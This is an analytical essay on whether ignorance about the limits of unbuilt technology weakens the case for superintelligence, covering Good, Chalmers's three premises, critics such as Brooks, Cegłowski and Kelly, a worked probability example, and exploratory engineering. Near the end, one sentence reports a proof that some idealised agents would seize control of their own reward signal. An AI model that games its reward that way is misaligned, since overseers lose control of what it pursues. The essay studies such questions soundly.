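# Whether the unknown limits of AI undercut the case for superintelligence, and what should count as superintelligence

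## The argument that human-level AI leads to superintelligence

Superintelligence means an intellect that greatly exceeds human ability across nearly all domains. The word usually refers to a future AI system, and many arguments that AI could endanger humanity as a whole rely on the idea. These arguments tend to have two stages. First, researchers build human-level AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly as able as one ordinary person on most cognitive tasks. Then the researchers, or the AI itself, build systems far more able than any person.

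The second stage faces its own objection. Logic, physics, engineering and cost limit what any technology can do, and nobody knows where these feasibility limits lie for a machine that hasn't been built. How much this objection weakens the argument depends on what the second stage assumes.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one far better than any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever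 make", provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. The process is now usually called recursive self-improvement. AI does research that produces better AI, which then does the next round.

This version starts with a machine that is already far more intelligent than people. Good had sketched how to reach that point three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He wrote that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would then cost many times as much, but one with that of a baby Newton, or better, would cost only a small percentage more than the baby. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger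 and far more economical one.

The step past ordinary human ability thus rests on a guess about cost, for which Good gave no argument. He recognised that machines might instead hit a "ceiling" where they were superb at retrieving information and could translate and write uninspired music, but could do little more. An endnote adds that a brain with too many neurons might become impossible to organise, though Good preferred more mundane explanations for why people are not cleverer, such as that larger heads would make them top-heavy. He judged it "odds on" that the ceiling did not exist, and guessed that the explosion would come in 1978.

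The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who popularised the word "singularity" for this event, also said little to support the step from human-level AI to superintelligence. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that if people can create human equivalence in a machine, there is "little doubt that more intelligent beings can be constructed shortly thereafter".

### Chalmers's three premises

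The philosopher David Chalmers tried to supply what was missing, in a form that shows a doubter exactly which claim to deny. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes three grades of machine. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", his term for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

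1. AI will exist within centuries, unless a defeater intervenes.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow within decades, on the same condition.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow within decades, again on that condition.

If all three hold, superintelligence will arrive unless a defeater stops it. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to proceed. The argument allows generous periods, so it does not depend on superintelligence arriving soon. Chalmers said in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him. He measures intelligence by behaviour alone, which lets him set aside whether the machines would be conscious.

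Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, a system of law-governed parts, and people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers who have foresight should be able to produce it much faster. Both arguments use the brain as an existence proof, a working example that shows human-level intelligence is physically possible. Chalmers came to rely less on the argument from evolution. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his answer to a symposium of 26 articles on his paper, he accepted that Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom had raised a real difficulty for it. Beings who ask how likely intelligence is to evolve will always find that it evolved in their own case, however unlikely that was.

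The second premise relies on an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Chalmers points out that, by definition, if an extendible method produces AI, people will soon be able to extend it, and the extended method will produce AI+. The premise therefore depends on whether the method that first produces AI will be extendible. Biological reproduction is not, because it produces human-level intelligence all the time, but doing it better does not produce geniuses. Brain emulation is not extendible either, because beyond a certain point, making a copy of a brain more accurate does not make it more intelligent. Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution seem extendible to Chalmers, because people nearly always find ways to improve a program or a learning algorithm. Even if emulation came first, he expects that it would help researchers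 find an extendible method.

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh questions the claim that if machine learning produces human-level AI, people will soon improve the learning algorithm. He argues that progress on such algorithms has been neither quick nor easy, and that they often stop improving on a task whatever their designers try. He adds that deep learning, the technique behind recent AI, had advanced largely through bigger data sets and networks, and that no deep learning system had improved deep learning itself.

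This objection to the second premise is weaker than it looks. Chalmers spoke of extending the learning process as well as improving the algorithm, and training a bigger network on more data extends that process. The second premise also doesn't require the machine to improve itself, because people can extend the process. When the AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that no method is extendible without limit, Chalmers replied that a small, finite extension is enough to get from AI to AI+. Walsh's point about self-improvement applies to the third premise, where the machines take over the design work.

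The argument proceeds by induction. Call the first AI+ system AI₁ and its creator AI₀, and let δ be the difference in intelligence between them. If each system can create another that is more intelligent by at least δ, the series eventually reaches AI++. Each step depends on the proportionality thesis, the thesis that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Small departures from it matter a great deal. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence grows a hundredfold in 49 generations. But if the gain starts at 10% and halves with each generation, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting point.

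Chalmers's evidence for proportionality is thin. He observes that a fairly small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person meant that Turing could design a computer while the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is one observation from the start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries, and that it cannot show what happens after many rounds of improvement. The example also conflates intelligence with design ability, since plenty of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer.

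Thorstad's criticism leaves the thesis unsupported but does not show that it is false, and Chalmers concedes much of the point. In his reply he calls proportionality the key issue, regrets that no commentator took it up, and says that he has no knockdown argument that AI++ is possible. He also repeats a parody from a teacher in one of his audiences, which defines a superteacher as a teacher better than any existing one at every teaching activity. Since teaching teachers is a teaching activity, a superteacher could produce still better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" must follow. Hardly anyone would expect that. Good's argument has the same form, so its form cannot be what makes it persuasive. It also needs machine design to differ from teaching in some way that keeps the gains from shrinking, and whether it does is a question of fact.

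### The obstacles Chalmers lists

Chalmers groups the ways the explosion could fail into structural obstacles (the first three rows below), correlation obstacles, and manifestation obstacles (the last two rows).

| Obstacle | What would go wrong | Chalmers's view |
|---|---|---|
| Limits in intelligence space | People are already at or near the upper limit | It would be surprising if evolution had just come close to it |
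| Failure of takeoff | Higher intelligence is possible, but people cannot create it | The arguments for the first two premises suggest that they can |
| Diminishing returns | Each generation adds less than the one before | Perhaps the most serious structural obstacle |
| Weak correlation | The ability that feeds on itself brings few others with it | An open question, though enough abilities will probably follow |
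| Situational defeaters | Disaster, or a shortage of energy or money | He cannot rule out disaster; energy should last for many generations of AI+ |
| Motivational defeaters | People or machines decide not to build successors, or prevent others from doing so | The most likely defeaters |

Chalmers shows that the argument doesn't need a general notion of intelligence. It needs one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and a second ability that people care about and that rises with the first. The correlation obstacle therefore deserves more attention than its place in the list suggests, because an explosion in programming ability might improve scientific ability but not the ability to make peace. It is unclear whether the result should be called superintelligence.

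### Four senses of "possible"

People who argue about limits often shift between meanings of "possible". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Modality* distinguishes what is logically possible, what the laws of physics allow, and what technology allows. A fourth meaning is what is affordable.

Something is logically possible if it involves no contradiction. A spaceship that outruns light is logically possible, although the laws of nature forbid it. Something is physically possible if it is consistent with those laws. The encyclopedia's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) gives the example of a flight from London to New York in under an hour, which appears to be physically possible although nobody has built a plane that fast. Something is technically possible if people can do it with tools they have. Physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, can turn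 lead into gold by sending lead nuclei past each other at close to the speed of light. According to the Wigner Research Centre for Physics, this made about 86 billion gold nuclei between 2015 and 2018. They lasted a fraction of a second and together weighed 29 trillionths of a gram, far too little to make the method a practical source of gold. A train that travels at 150 miles per hour is both technically possible and affordable, and railways sell tickets for it.

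Chalmers's premises are predictions, so showing that something is logically or physically possible isn't enough to support them. The first premise requires human-level AI to be technically possible within centuries. The brain shows that human-level intelligence is physically possible, but Chalmers still has to argue that we could build it in that time. His exception for defeaters, which are obstacles that would prevent the predicted outcome, covers whether AI is affordable, because he counts a shortage of resources as a defeater. Anyone who drops that exception and simply predicts AI must also claim that someone will be able to pay for it.

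The second premise requires that intelligence greater than that of the best human mind be physically possible, and that people have the technical means to reach it within decades. Chalmers's "AI" may be no more intelligent than an average person. The most gifted people show that intelligence well above that level is physically possible, but they cannot show that anything more intelligent than themselves is.

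The third premise requires that intelligence can exceed the human level by a huge margin, as wide as the gap between mouse and human. The technical requirement also changes, since what is technically possible depends on who is building. A design beyond any human engineer might be routine for AI+, which is the idea behind the intelligence explosion. But each generation has to be able to build its successor, and once defeaters are no longer set aside, it also has to obtain the chips and energy to do so.

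### Where doubt enters

Even people who grant human-level AI disagree about the step beyond it, which covers the second and third premises. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which 170 respondents, most of them AI researchers, were asked to suppose that machines could already do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Their median estimate of the chance that machines would then greatly surpass every human in most professions was 10% within two years and 75% within thirty. The median thirty-year estimate was 90% among people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence, and 50% among the most-cited authors in AI, of whom only 29 replied. The survey is old and measures opinion, but it does show this disagreement.

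The argument also depends on how superintelligence is defined, because a less demanding definition leaves its defenders less to justify. Good's machine must far surpass every person at every intellectual activity. Chalmers requires a machine to be as far beyond humans as humans are beyond mice, while Bostrom requires an intellect that greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains of interest. The survey question required a machine to surpass people only in most professions. A machine could meet the survey's definition and fall far short of Chalmers's, so the same forecast can count as a prediction of superintelligence under one definition but not the other. Walsh, for example, predicted superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years but rejected the runaway growth that Good and Chalmers describe.

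*Humanity in the Age of AI* (December 2025) described the intelligence explosion as a theoretical possibility that nobody had observed. A year later, AI systems prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and they do a growing share of the research used to develop their successors. Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, had already declared in June 2025 that "the takeoff has started". *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) asks whether AI has begun to improve itself.

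## The objection that nobody knows the limits of a technology not yet built

Chalmers's second and third premises are predictions about machines that nobody has built. Some critics hold that nobody knows enough to make such predictions, though they don't try to prove that superintelligence is impossible. They argue that people learn the limits of a technology by building it or by understanding the laws that govern it, and that supporters of superintelligence have done neither. The main statements of this view predate large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text and can answer questions on almost any subject.

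### Newton and the iPhone

The roboticist Rodney Brooks co-founded iRobot and once directed MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. In *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (MIT Technology Review, 2017), he imagines handing an iPhone to Isaac Newton. Newton had split sunlight with a prism, but he had no science of electricity and never separated chemistry from alchemy. He would see the phone play films and music and do arithmetic very fast, but he would have no way to tell what it could not do. Prisms work forever, so he might expect the same of the phone and never guess that it needs charging. Since it makes light without fire, he might wonder whether it could also turn lead into gold.

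Brooks bases his objection on the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke's statement that any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic. He argues that if a future technology is far enough from anything people understand, they don't know its limits and can credit it with any power they like. Brooks says people often tell him in debates about AGI that he fails to grasp how powerful it will be. He replies that this is not an argument, because nobody knows how to build AGI or whether it can exist, so nobody knows its properties. He concludes that claims about its powers can never be refuted and rest on faith.

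The human brain proves that human-level intelligence is possible, which answers part of this objection, but it doesn't show how far beyond that level a machine could go.

*Superintelligence* (2016), a talk that the essayist and programmer Maciej Cegłowski published on his site Idle Words, opens with the physicists who prepared the first atomic bomb test in 1945. They asked whether the explosion could set the atmosphere on fire through self-sustaining fusion of nitrogen nuclei, and calculated that the margin of safety was satisfactory. They could trust this limit on the bomb's effects because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well. Nobody has comparable laws for intelligence. Cegłowski compares today's understanding of the mind to that of seventeenth-century alchemists, who experimented carefully and rightly believed that matter consists of tiny particles, but couldn't tell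 which of their clues mattered. They built their system around mercury, for example, because it was the only metal they knew that was liquid at room temperature.

Cegłowski also doubts that anyone can simply increase intelligence. People use the word for reasoning, language, prediction, understanding others and skill at designing AI. He says we can't know whether intelligence is a quantity that can be maximized when we can define it only by pointing at ourselves. Human-level intelligence might be a trade-off, and a much more intelligent mind might be crippled by despair or spend all its time in contemplation.

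His examples are half in jest, but they raise a serious possibility. If improving one ability weakens another, a designer who pushes for more intelligence could end up with a mind that achieves less. But Cegłowski offers no evidence that this happens just above the human level, and one of his own examples suggests a way around such trade-offs. Before the industrial age, he says, someone who met a cheetah might have thought that nothing could go faster. A motorcycle does, although evolution had no direct path to one. Like all animals, a cheetah gives up other abilities for its speed, but engineers who build with steel and petrol don't face the same trade-off.

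Despite his mocking tone, he also grants that no physical law caps intelligence at the human level, and he sees no reason to assume that people are anywhere near the limit. The smartest possible mind might be twice as smart as a person or sixty thousand times as smart. He calls how much smarter it could be an empirical question that we don't know how to answer.

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, is less willing to leave the question open. In The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in 2017, he lists five assumptions behind the expectation of superhuman AI, one of which is that intelligence can expand without limit. He finds no evidence for it. As far as science knows, he writes, no physical quantity is infinite, and he gives temperature and speed as examples. Intelligence should therefore have a maximum too. Kelly asks why that maximum couldn't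 be us, or lie only a short distance above us. (He also thinks that intelligence has many dimensions, so that "smarter than humans" has no single meaning.)

Kelly also looked for signs of unlimited growth in AI's record. He asked AI experts whether their systems' performance was rising exponentially, and they told him that they had no measure of intelligence and that progress didn't work that way. Only the resources going into AI were growing exponentially. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, a leading believer in the singularity, wrote to him that each additional level of ability requires an exponential increase in computation and in the complexity of the algorithms. Kelly reads this as nearly the opposite of an explosion, since ability rises only one step at a time while the effort required grows exponentially.

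But the argument for superintelligence only requires the limit of intelligence to be well above us, not infinite. Speed is limited too, but the speed of light is about ten million times a cheetah's top speed. Even Chalmers's AI++ is only a finite distance above us. Brooks makes the same mistake when he objects that "nothing in the universe is without limit". That is a good answer to anyone who calls AI all-powerful, but it doesn't challenge Chalmers's premises. Kelly's question about why the maximum couldn't be us is more relevant, and answering it requires evidence about where the limit lies.

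### How an "if" turns into a "then"

Ten years before Brooks and Kelly, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann described how speculation can turn into a forecast without new evidence. In *If and Then*, a paper on the ethics of nanotechnology and human enhancement, Nordmann (2007) complained of sentences that begin by supposing some remote technology and end with a consequence that needs attention now. The technology is merely possible at the start of such a sentence but seems inevitable by the end.

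One of his examples concerns life extension. He says it is legitimate to ask whether withholding immortality would amount to murder if we ever learned to stop ageing. Some advocates turn this into the charge that anyone who doubts the research today is complicit in murder. Reasoning about AI can go wrong in the same way. It is reasonable to say that if an AI could improve itself without limit, we could not control it. But concluding from this that we will not be able to control self-improving AI assumes that an AI can improve itself without limit, which nobody has shown.

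Nordmann also shows how a trend can hide the missing step. According to the minutes of one workshop, paralysed patients with brain implants could spell out words at 40 bits a minute, up from 2 bits a minute in 2002, and communication might be as fast as natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at that rate. Nordmann objected that there was no such trend to continue. The patients controlled a device by concentrating, and he saw no reason to think that more of this would lead to the transmission of thoughts. He also criticised the assumption that engineers can build anything the laws of nature allow, which confuses physical with technical possibility.

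He contrasts this with global warming, where politicians and the public became convinced that the trend was real before they discussed what to do. He is right that someone who argues from an "if" should check whether present conditions make it likely to come true. But the answer can change as conditions do, and there is far more evidence today than in 2007 about whether human-level AI is likely.

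Nordmann applies the criticism to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had written that assuming human-level AI to be impossible, or thousands of years away, was at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite. Bostrom added that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI rested on a big assumption that could well prove false. Nordmann accuses him of treating uncertainty as if it made both outcomes equally likely, and of shifting the burden of proof as creationists do when they demand absolute proof of evolution. The first accusation has some basis in Bostrom's phrase "at least as unwarranted". But Bostrom concluded only that people should consider the possibility, which doesn't require even odds.

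In 2008 the philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann, who had called ethical concern a scarce resource that people shouldn't squander on incredible futures. Roache argued that a ban on speculative scenarios would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance and rule out some of the most important work in ethics. If an outcome would be bad enough, it can be worth preparing for even when it is very unlikely. Roache therefore judged scenarios by how much value is at stake rather than by whether they are speculative. *Mind the gap revisited* (Nordmann and Rip, 2009) nevertheless repeated the warning against "speculative ethics".

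Roache wins the argument about what is worth discussing, but does not refute Nordmann's other complaint, that if-and-then reasoning makes speculative futures look more probable than anyone has reason to believe. Roache set this complaint aside, arguing that it gives no compelling case against speculation in ethics. That may be so, but it is the part of Nordmann's criticism that matters for judging whether superintelligence will arrive, because people can have good reason to prepare for something without having good reason to expect it.

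Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, answer a related argument from sceptics that we needn't worry about what AI might become because we don't understand intelligence. They reply that we may still be able to prepare for a future that is hard to predict. Like Roache's, this is a point about prudence. They are less careful about prediction when they describe AI's progress as "exponential and unpredictable", because nobody can be sure that unpredictable progress will stay exponential.

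### What follows from not knowing

An undercutting objection removes the support for a claim without showing that the claim is false. If a thermometer reads 30 degrees but turns out to be broken, the reading is no longer a reason to think the room is hot, but it doesn't show that the room is cold either. To show that superintelligence will not arrive, the critics would need separate evidence, such as a law that caps intelligence or a cost that nobody could ever pay.

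The objection seriously weakens arguments that rested on confidence alone. Vinge's "little doubt" and Good's guess about the cost of a baby Newton had almost no other support. Arguments that offer evidence about limits remain open, and have to be judged on that evidence.

Kelly makes the easy mistake of treating a lack of evidence for a high limit on intelligence as evidence for a low one. He begins by finding no evidence that intelligence can grow without limit and ends by saying that all the evidence makes a singularity highly unlikely, though he admits that he could be wrong and that the chance is above zero. His examples of finite physical quantities don't show how high the limit on intelligence is.

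We also cannot turn ignorance into a probability by treating all limits as equally likely. Suppose, using Cegłowski's figures, that the limit lies between one and sixty thousand times human intelligence. If every value in that range is equally likely, the chance that the limit is below twice the human level is about 1 in 60,000. If every doubling is equally likely, the chance is about 6%, because the range contains roughly sixteen doublings. We have no reason to prefer either calculation, and nobody has a unit in which "twice as intelligent" has a clear meaning. Anyone who thinks the limit is near, or that it is remote, needs a reason for placing it there.

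The objection therefore applies to confident denials as well, including one in Brooks's own essay. Near the start, he lists "the Singularity" among the "things that are not going to happen", along with AI that has different values from ours and might try to destroy us. A few paragraphs later, he says that the properties of AGI are completely unknown. If so, he can't rule out the singularity on the basis of what AGI can or cannot do. His denial has to rest on his other arguments, such as the long record of failed predictions about AI and the tendency of exponential trends to stop.

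Newton could also either overestimate or underestimate the phone. He might expect it to make gold, which it can't, but he would hardly have guessed that its owner could use it to talk to someone on another continent. Brooks gives a real example of underestimation. The US military developed GPS to deliver munitions precisely, and its early engineers did not foresee that it would help synchronise the electrical grid or that a receiver would fit in a wristwatch. Brooks even writes that people are probably underestimating AI's long-term prospects.

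His description of the AI of 2017 shows how quickly knowledge of limits can go out of date. He wrote that a program able to label a photograph "people playing Frisbee in a park" had no chance of saying whether a person can eat a Frisbee or whether a three-month-old can play with one. He was right about those programs, but AI systems now answer such questions easily, so the limits he identified were limits of the technology of the time, not of AI in general.

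### A worked example

The prediction that superintelligence will arrive by the route Chalmers describes is wrong if any one of several steps fails. Uncertainty about each step therefore still counts more heavily against the prediction than against its denial. This gives some support to Thorstad, who places the burden of proof on those who expect an intelligence explosion.

Some invented probabilities show how much difference it makes. Let the chance that someone builds human-level AI be 0.9. Headroom is the distance between the best human performance on a task and the best performance possible. Let the chance that there is large headroom across most domains, given human-level AI, be 0.9 as well. Finally, suppose that if both of these hold, the chance that people or their machines can reach most of that headroom at a price someone will pay is 0.8. Multiplying the three gives

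0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.648,

or about 65%. Now suppose that the critics persuade someone that nobody knows the limits of intelligence, and this person cuts the second number while leaving the others alone.

| Chance of large headroom | Calculation | Chance of superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 | 65% |
| 0.6 | 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 | 43% |
| 0.3 | 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.8 | 22% |
| 0.01 | 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.8 | 0.7% |

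With the chance of large headroom at 0.3, the objection has made superintelligence unlikely rather than likely, but its probability is still 22%. To bring that below 1%, this person would have to put the chance of large headroom below about 1.4%. They would have to be almost certain that the limit lies near the human level, and Brooks says nobody has that kind of knowledge.

The figures could be lower, because someone who doubts that there is much headroom may also expect any headroom to be hard to reach. If the third number falls from 0.8 to 0.4 along with the second, the result is about 11%. The figures could also be higher, because the calculation covers only one route. An AI might far exceed people in most domains while still lacking some ordinary human skill, and so never pass through a recognisably human-level stage.

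A stricter sceptic might refuse to estimate the chance of large headroom, because we don't know enough to justify any figure. That chance could then be anything from 0 to 100%, and the chance of superintelligence anything from 0 to 72%. This position is consistent, but someone who holds it can't call superintelligence improbable. Kelly compares a superhuman AI to an asteroid strike, a remote threat that shouldn't govern policy. Neither a 22% chance nor a refusal to estimate supports that comparison, which would need positive evidence that one of the steps will fail.

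### Claims that can be tested

Brooks objects that claims about AGI can never be refuted, and he is right about one way of arguing. Someone describes a feat that a superintelligence would perform, a critic names an obstacle, and the first person answers that a superintelligence would find a way around it. The same answer can be given to every obstacle, so no fact could count against the claim. To avoid this, the person making the claim has to say in advance what the machine could not do, or what would show that it could do less than expected.

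Predictions without a date have a similar problem, because "superintelligence will arrive some day" can't be proved wrong on any particular day. Chalmers sets a period of decades but makes an exception for defeaters, so his prediction is testable only if people agree beforehand on what counts as one. Otherwise a believer could explain away every failure by finding a defeater afterwards.

A claim can be hard to refute without being a matter of faith. Searching can't refute "There is life on some other planet", since the next planet might always have it, but a single discovery would prove it. "Some machine could far exceed human intelligence" has the same form. One such machine would refute its denial, but no number of failures could prove the denial. This difference comes from the form of the two claims and doesn't make either more likely.

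Many claims about superintelligence can also turn out to be false, as other predictions do. Good's date for the intelligence explosion, 1978, passed without one. Kurzweil told Kelly he was comfortable with 2029 as the date when AI would be comparable to the human neocortex, the outer layer of the brain that handles much of our thinking. If human-level AI arrives, people can also check the forecasts in Müller and Bostrom's survey.

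People can test the mechanisms behind these forecasts sooner than the forecasts themselves. If human ability is close to the limit, AI systems should improve quickly until they match the best people and then slow sharply, in one field after another. If the limit is far above human ability and the methods can take AI well beyond that ability, progress should continue past the human level without a marked change. If AI speeds up AI research, each generation of systems should reduce the time or human work needed to produce the next. If abilities rise together, as Chalmers hopes, gains in programming should bring gains in fields for which nobody trained the system. These tests would not show how high the final limit is, but each would provide evidence about a premise that Brooks treated as untestable.

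### Brooks after large language models

Brooks's argument has changed since LLMs arrived. In 2017 he said that nobody could know the limits of AGI. Brooks (2025) claimed to know the limits of existing systems better than their admirers did, telling readers that they were making fundamental errors about the technologies "and where their boundaries lie". This is a stronger claim, and he can support it with evidence because the systems exist. He denied that AI was about to eliminate coding as a job or replace scientists. Nearly two years later both professions survive, although AI does a growing share of AI research.

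A year later, in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) asked himself whether he had seen LLMs coming and answered "No and yes". In 2018 he had predicted that the next big thing in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027 and would build on already published research. LLMs fitted both parts of that prediction, but he had no idea that they would be the next big thing. He judged that popular hype about AI had peaked. He wrote that LLMs learn which word is likely to come next, not facts about the world, so they produce text that sounds like an answer whether or not it is true. He did see real progress in coding assistants, which he called a narrow use. AI systems have since proved theorems, which took much more than producing text that sounds right.

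By August 2026 Brooks was arguing mainly from the history of technology. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, he estimates that a new research idea takes ten to twenty years to produce a solid laboratory demonstration, and that software typically takes twenty years or more to spread widely. Technologies that reshaped the world economy needed over fifty years of large-scale use to do so. When a reader suggested that these periods were getting shorter, Brooks replied that there was no reason to think this time was different. Unlike his argument about magic, this one offers positive evidence against a rapid transformation, and faster adoption could prove it wrong. But if intelligence far beyond ours is possible, slow research and adoption would delay it without lowering the limits of AI.

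In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) also still predicts that no robot will seem as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048, and that none will understand people as a six-year-old does before 2050. He bases these dates on his fifty years in the field, and they can't be derived from the claim that nobody knows the limits of a future technology. A single robot could prove either prediction wrong.

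## The case that human ability is not a ceiling

Brooks and Cegłowski are right that nobody can list the powers of a machine that nobody has built. But people may still be able to show that some machine could do at least a certain amount, and that no machine could do more than some larger amount. The human brain sets the lower bound for intelligence, and the laws of physics set the upper one. Defenders of superintelligence argue that these bounds are far apart and that machines can exceed the lower one.

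### Exploratory engineering

The engineer Eric Drexler, best known for proposing factories that build things molecule by molecule, calls this way of reasoning exploratory engineering. In a passage quoted in Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009), he compares it to the first phase of ordinary design. Here, though, the engineer designs a device to learn what a future technology could do, not to build it now. If the design would work, it sets a lower bound, because future engineers can do at least that well and may find something better.

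Drexler's example is the rocket. In the early twentieth century, nobody had the skills and metalworking techniques to build a large space vehicle. But physicists understood rocket propulsion, and engineers could estimate the strength and weight of a large aluminium structure. People who studied the problem were confident that multistage chemical rockets could reach orbit. According to a book review on Fourmilab, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky had shown this by 1903, although he had no idea how to build the engines, fuel tanks or guidance systems.

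The central calculation is short. If a rocket expels exhaust at speed v while its mass falls from m₀ to m₁, its own speed rises by

v × ln(m₀/m₁).

Reaching orbit takes about 9.5 kilometres per second, allowing for gravity and air resistance. With exhaust at 4 kilometres per second, a rocket must start about eleven times heavier than it finishes, so over 90% of it must be propellant. With two stages, the rocket only has to start each burn about 3.3 times heavier than it ends it, because the first stage drops away with its empty tanks. An engineer who doesn't know how good future engines will be can assume poor ones and add another stage. If the design still reaches orbit, the uncertainty doesn't matter. Such wide margins allow firm conclusions about devices nobody can build yet.

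Luke Muehlhauser and Bill Hibbard collect other successes in *Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence* (2014). In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman argued from known physics that the whole *Encyclopaedia Britannica* could fit on the head of a pin, and in 2007 Israeli scientists printed the Hebrew Bible on an even smaller area. Alan Turing worked out what mechanical computers could and could not do several years before anyone built one. Researchers began writing algorithms for quantum computers in the 1980s, long before they had machines that could run most of them.

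A list of successes doesn't show how often the method fails, and Drexler's main application of it, molecular manufacturing, remains unproven. According to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, he calculated that molecular manufacturing could produce computers that perform 10¹⁶ instructions per second per watt. The physicist Richard Jones, a critic of the programme, writes in *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems* that Drexler's technical book contains no obvious errors and that its proposals don't obviously break physical laws, though he still sees real difficulties with them.

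The economist Robin Hanson accepts that physics allows advanced nanotechnology, but objects in *My Critique Of Drexler* that the method gives little indication of when the technology will arrive. He guessed that the world had come 10–30% of the way in the 27 years since Drexler's first book, and so had one to three centuries to go. Drexler expected the change to be sudden, but Hanson found no argument for this except that the finished technology would work fast.

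### Why minds are harder than rockets

Tsiolkovsky could calculate a rocket's speed from quantities he could estimate, such as exhaust speed and mass. Nobody has an equation for calculating a computer's ability to do science or negotiate a treaty from its speed and memory. The nearest thing is a scaling law, a curve fitted to existing AI systems that relates computing power to performance. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report released in June 2026 and since revised, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues say that such curves have predicted well over limited ranges, but that simple ones sometimes break down. Because the curves are fitted to systems that people have already built, extending them to systems far beyond those is less reliable than applying a physical law.

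There is a mathematical theory of the best possible mind, but it has a different weakness. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two of the DeepMind report's authors, defined the intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

The sum covers every environment μ that a computer could simulate, and each environment includes the agent's task. V is the reward the agent can expect to earn there, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for more. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI gets the highest possible score. It considers every computable explanation of what it has observed, gives more weight to simpler ones, and chooses the actions with the best expected long-term reward.

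No computer can run AIXI or calculate the score exactly. Genewein and colleagues compare the theory to thermodynamics, which isn't a guide to building a modern engine. But engineers can measure how far an engine falls short of the thermodynamic limit, and nobody can measure the gap between a person and AIXI. The score also averages over all computable tasks, most of which nobody will care about. People could be far below AIXI on that average and still be close to the best possible at some tasks that matter to them.

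Muehlhauser and Hibbard admit that they stretch Drexler's idea "a bit beyond" its original definition when they apply it to AI. Because AIXI is uncomputable, they instead use simpler versions that a computer could run in principle. Their examples concern how such agents would behave. One is a proof by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau that some of them would seize control of their own reward signal, much as rats in the 1950s pressed a lever wired to the reward circuits of their brains. Such results are useful for safety research, but they don't show how capable a practical machine could become.

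The known upper bounds on machine intelligence also give no reason to place the ceiling at the human level, because they apply to brains as well. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) names two things he thinks no machine will ever do, however intelligent: break the laws of physics, or compute something that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, cannot. He adds that experts have often been wrong to call other feats impossible for machines, such as beating a top professional at Go.

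Exploratory engineering therefore works well for the physical properties of a thinking machine, such as its speed, memory and energy use, but we can't use it to predict what the machine would achieve with them.

### The brain as an existence proof

AI Impacts' *Will Superhuman AI be created?* (2022) sets out the argument for feasibility step by step. It calls AI superhuman if it matches people on virtually all tasks and substantially surpasses them on some, which is less than superintelligence requires. Its first step is more careful than the usual claim that the brain proves human-level intelligence possible, because no single brain can do every task as well as the person who is best at it. If each brain only had room for the knowledge of one career, a machine that could do every career might need far more storage and cost far more. The paper therefore uses the whole human population as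 its existence proof, since the population can do any task as well as its best member for the cost of one person's labour.

The second step is that nothing suggests brains are near the limit of possible intelligence. AI Impacts grants that they are at the limit for some tasks. People can play tic-tac-toe perfectly, and nobody could get much more value out of choosing lunch from a menu. But people don't play Go perfectly, and even a task that they do perfectly can usually be done faster or more cheaply. AI Impacts acknowledges that it had not seen a careful accounting of how many tasks leave room for improvement.

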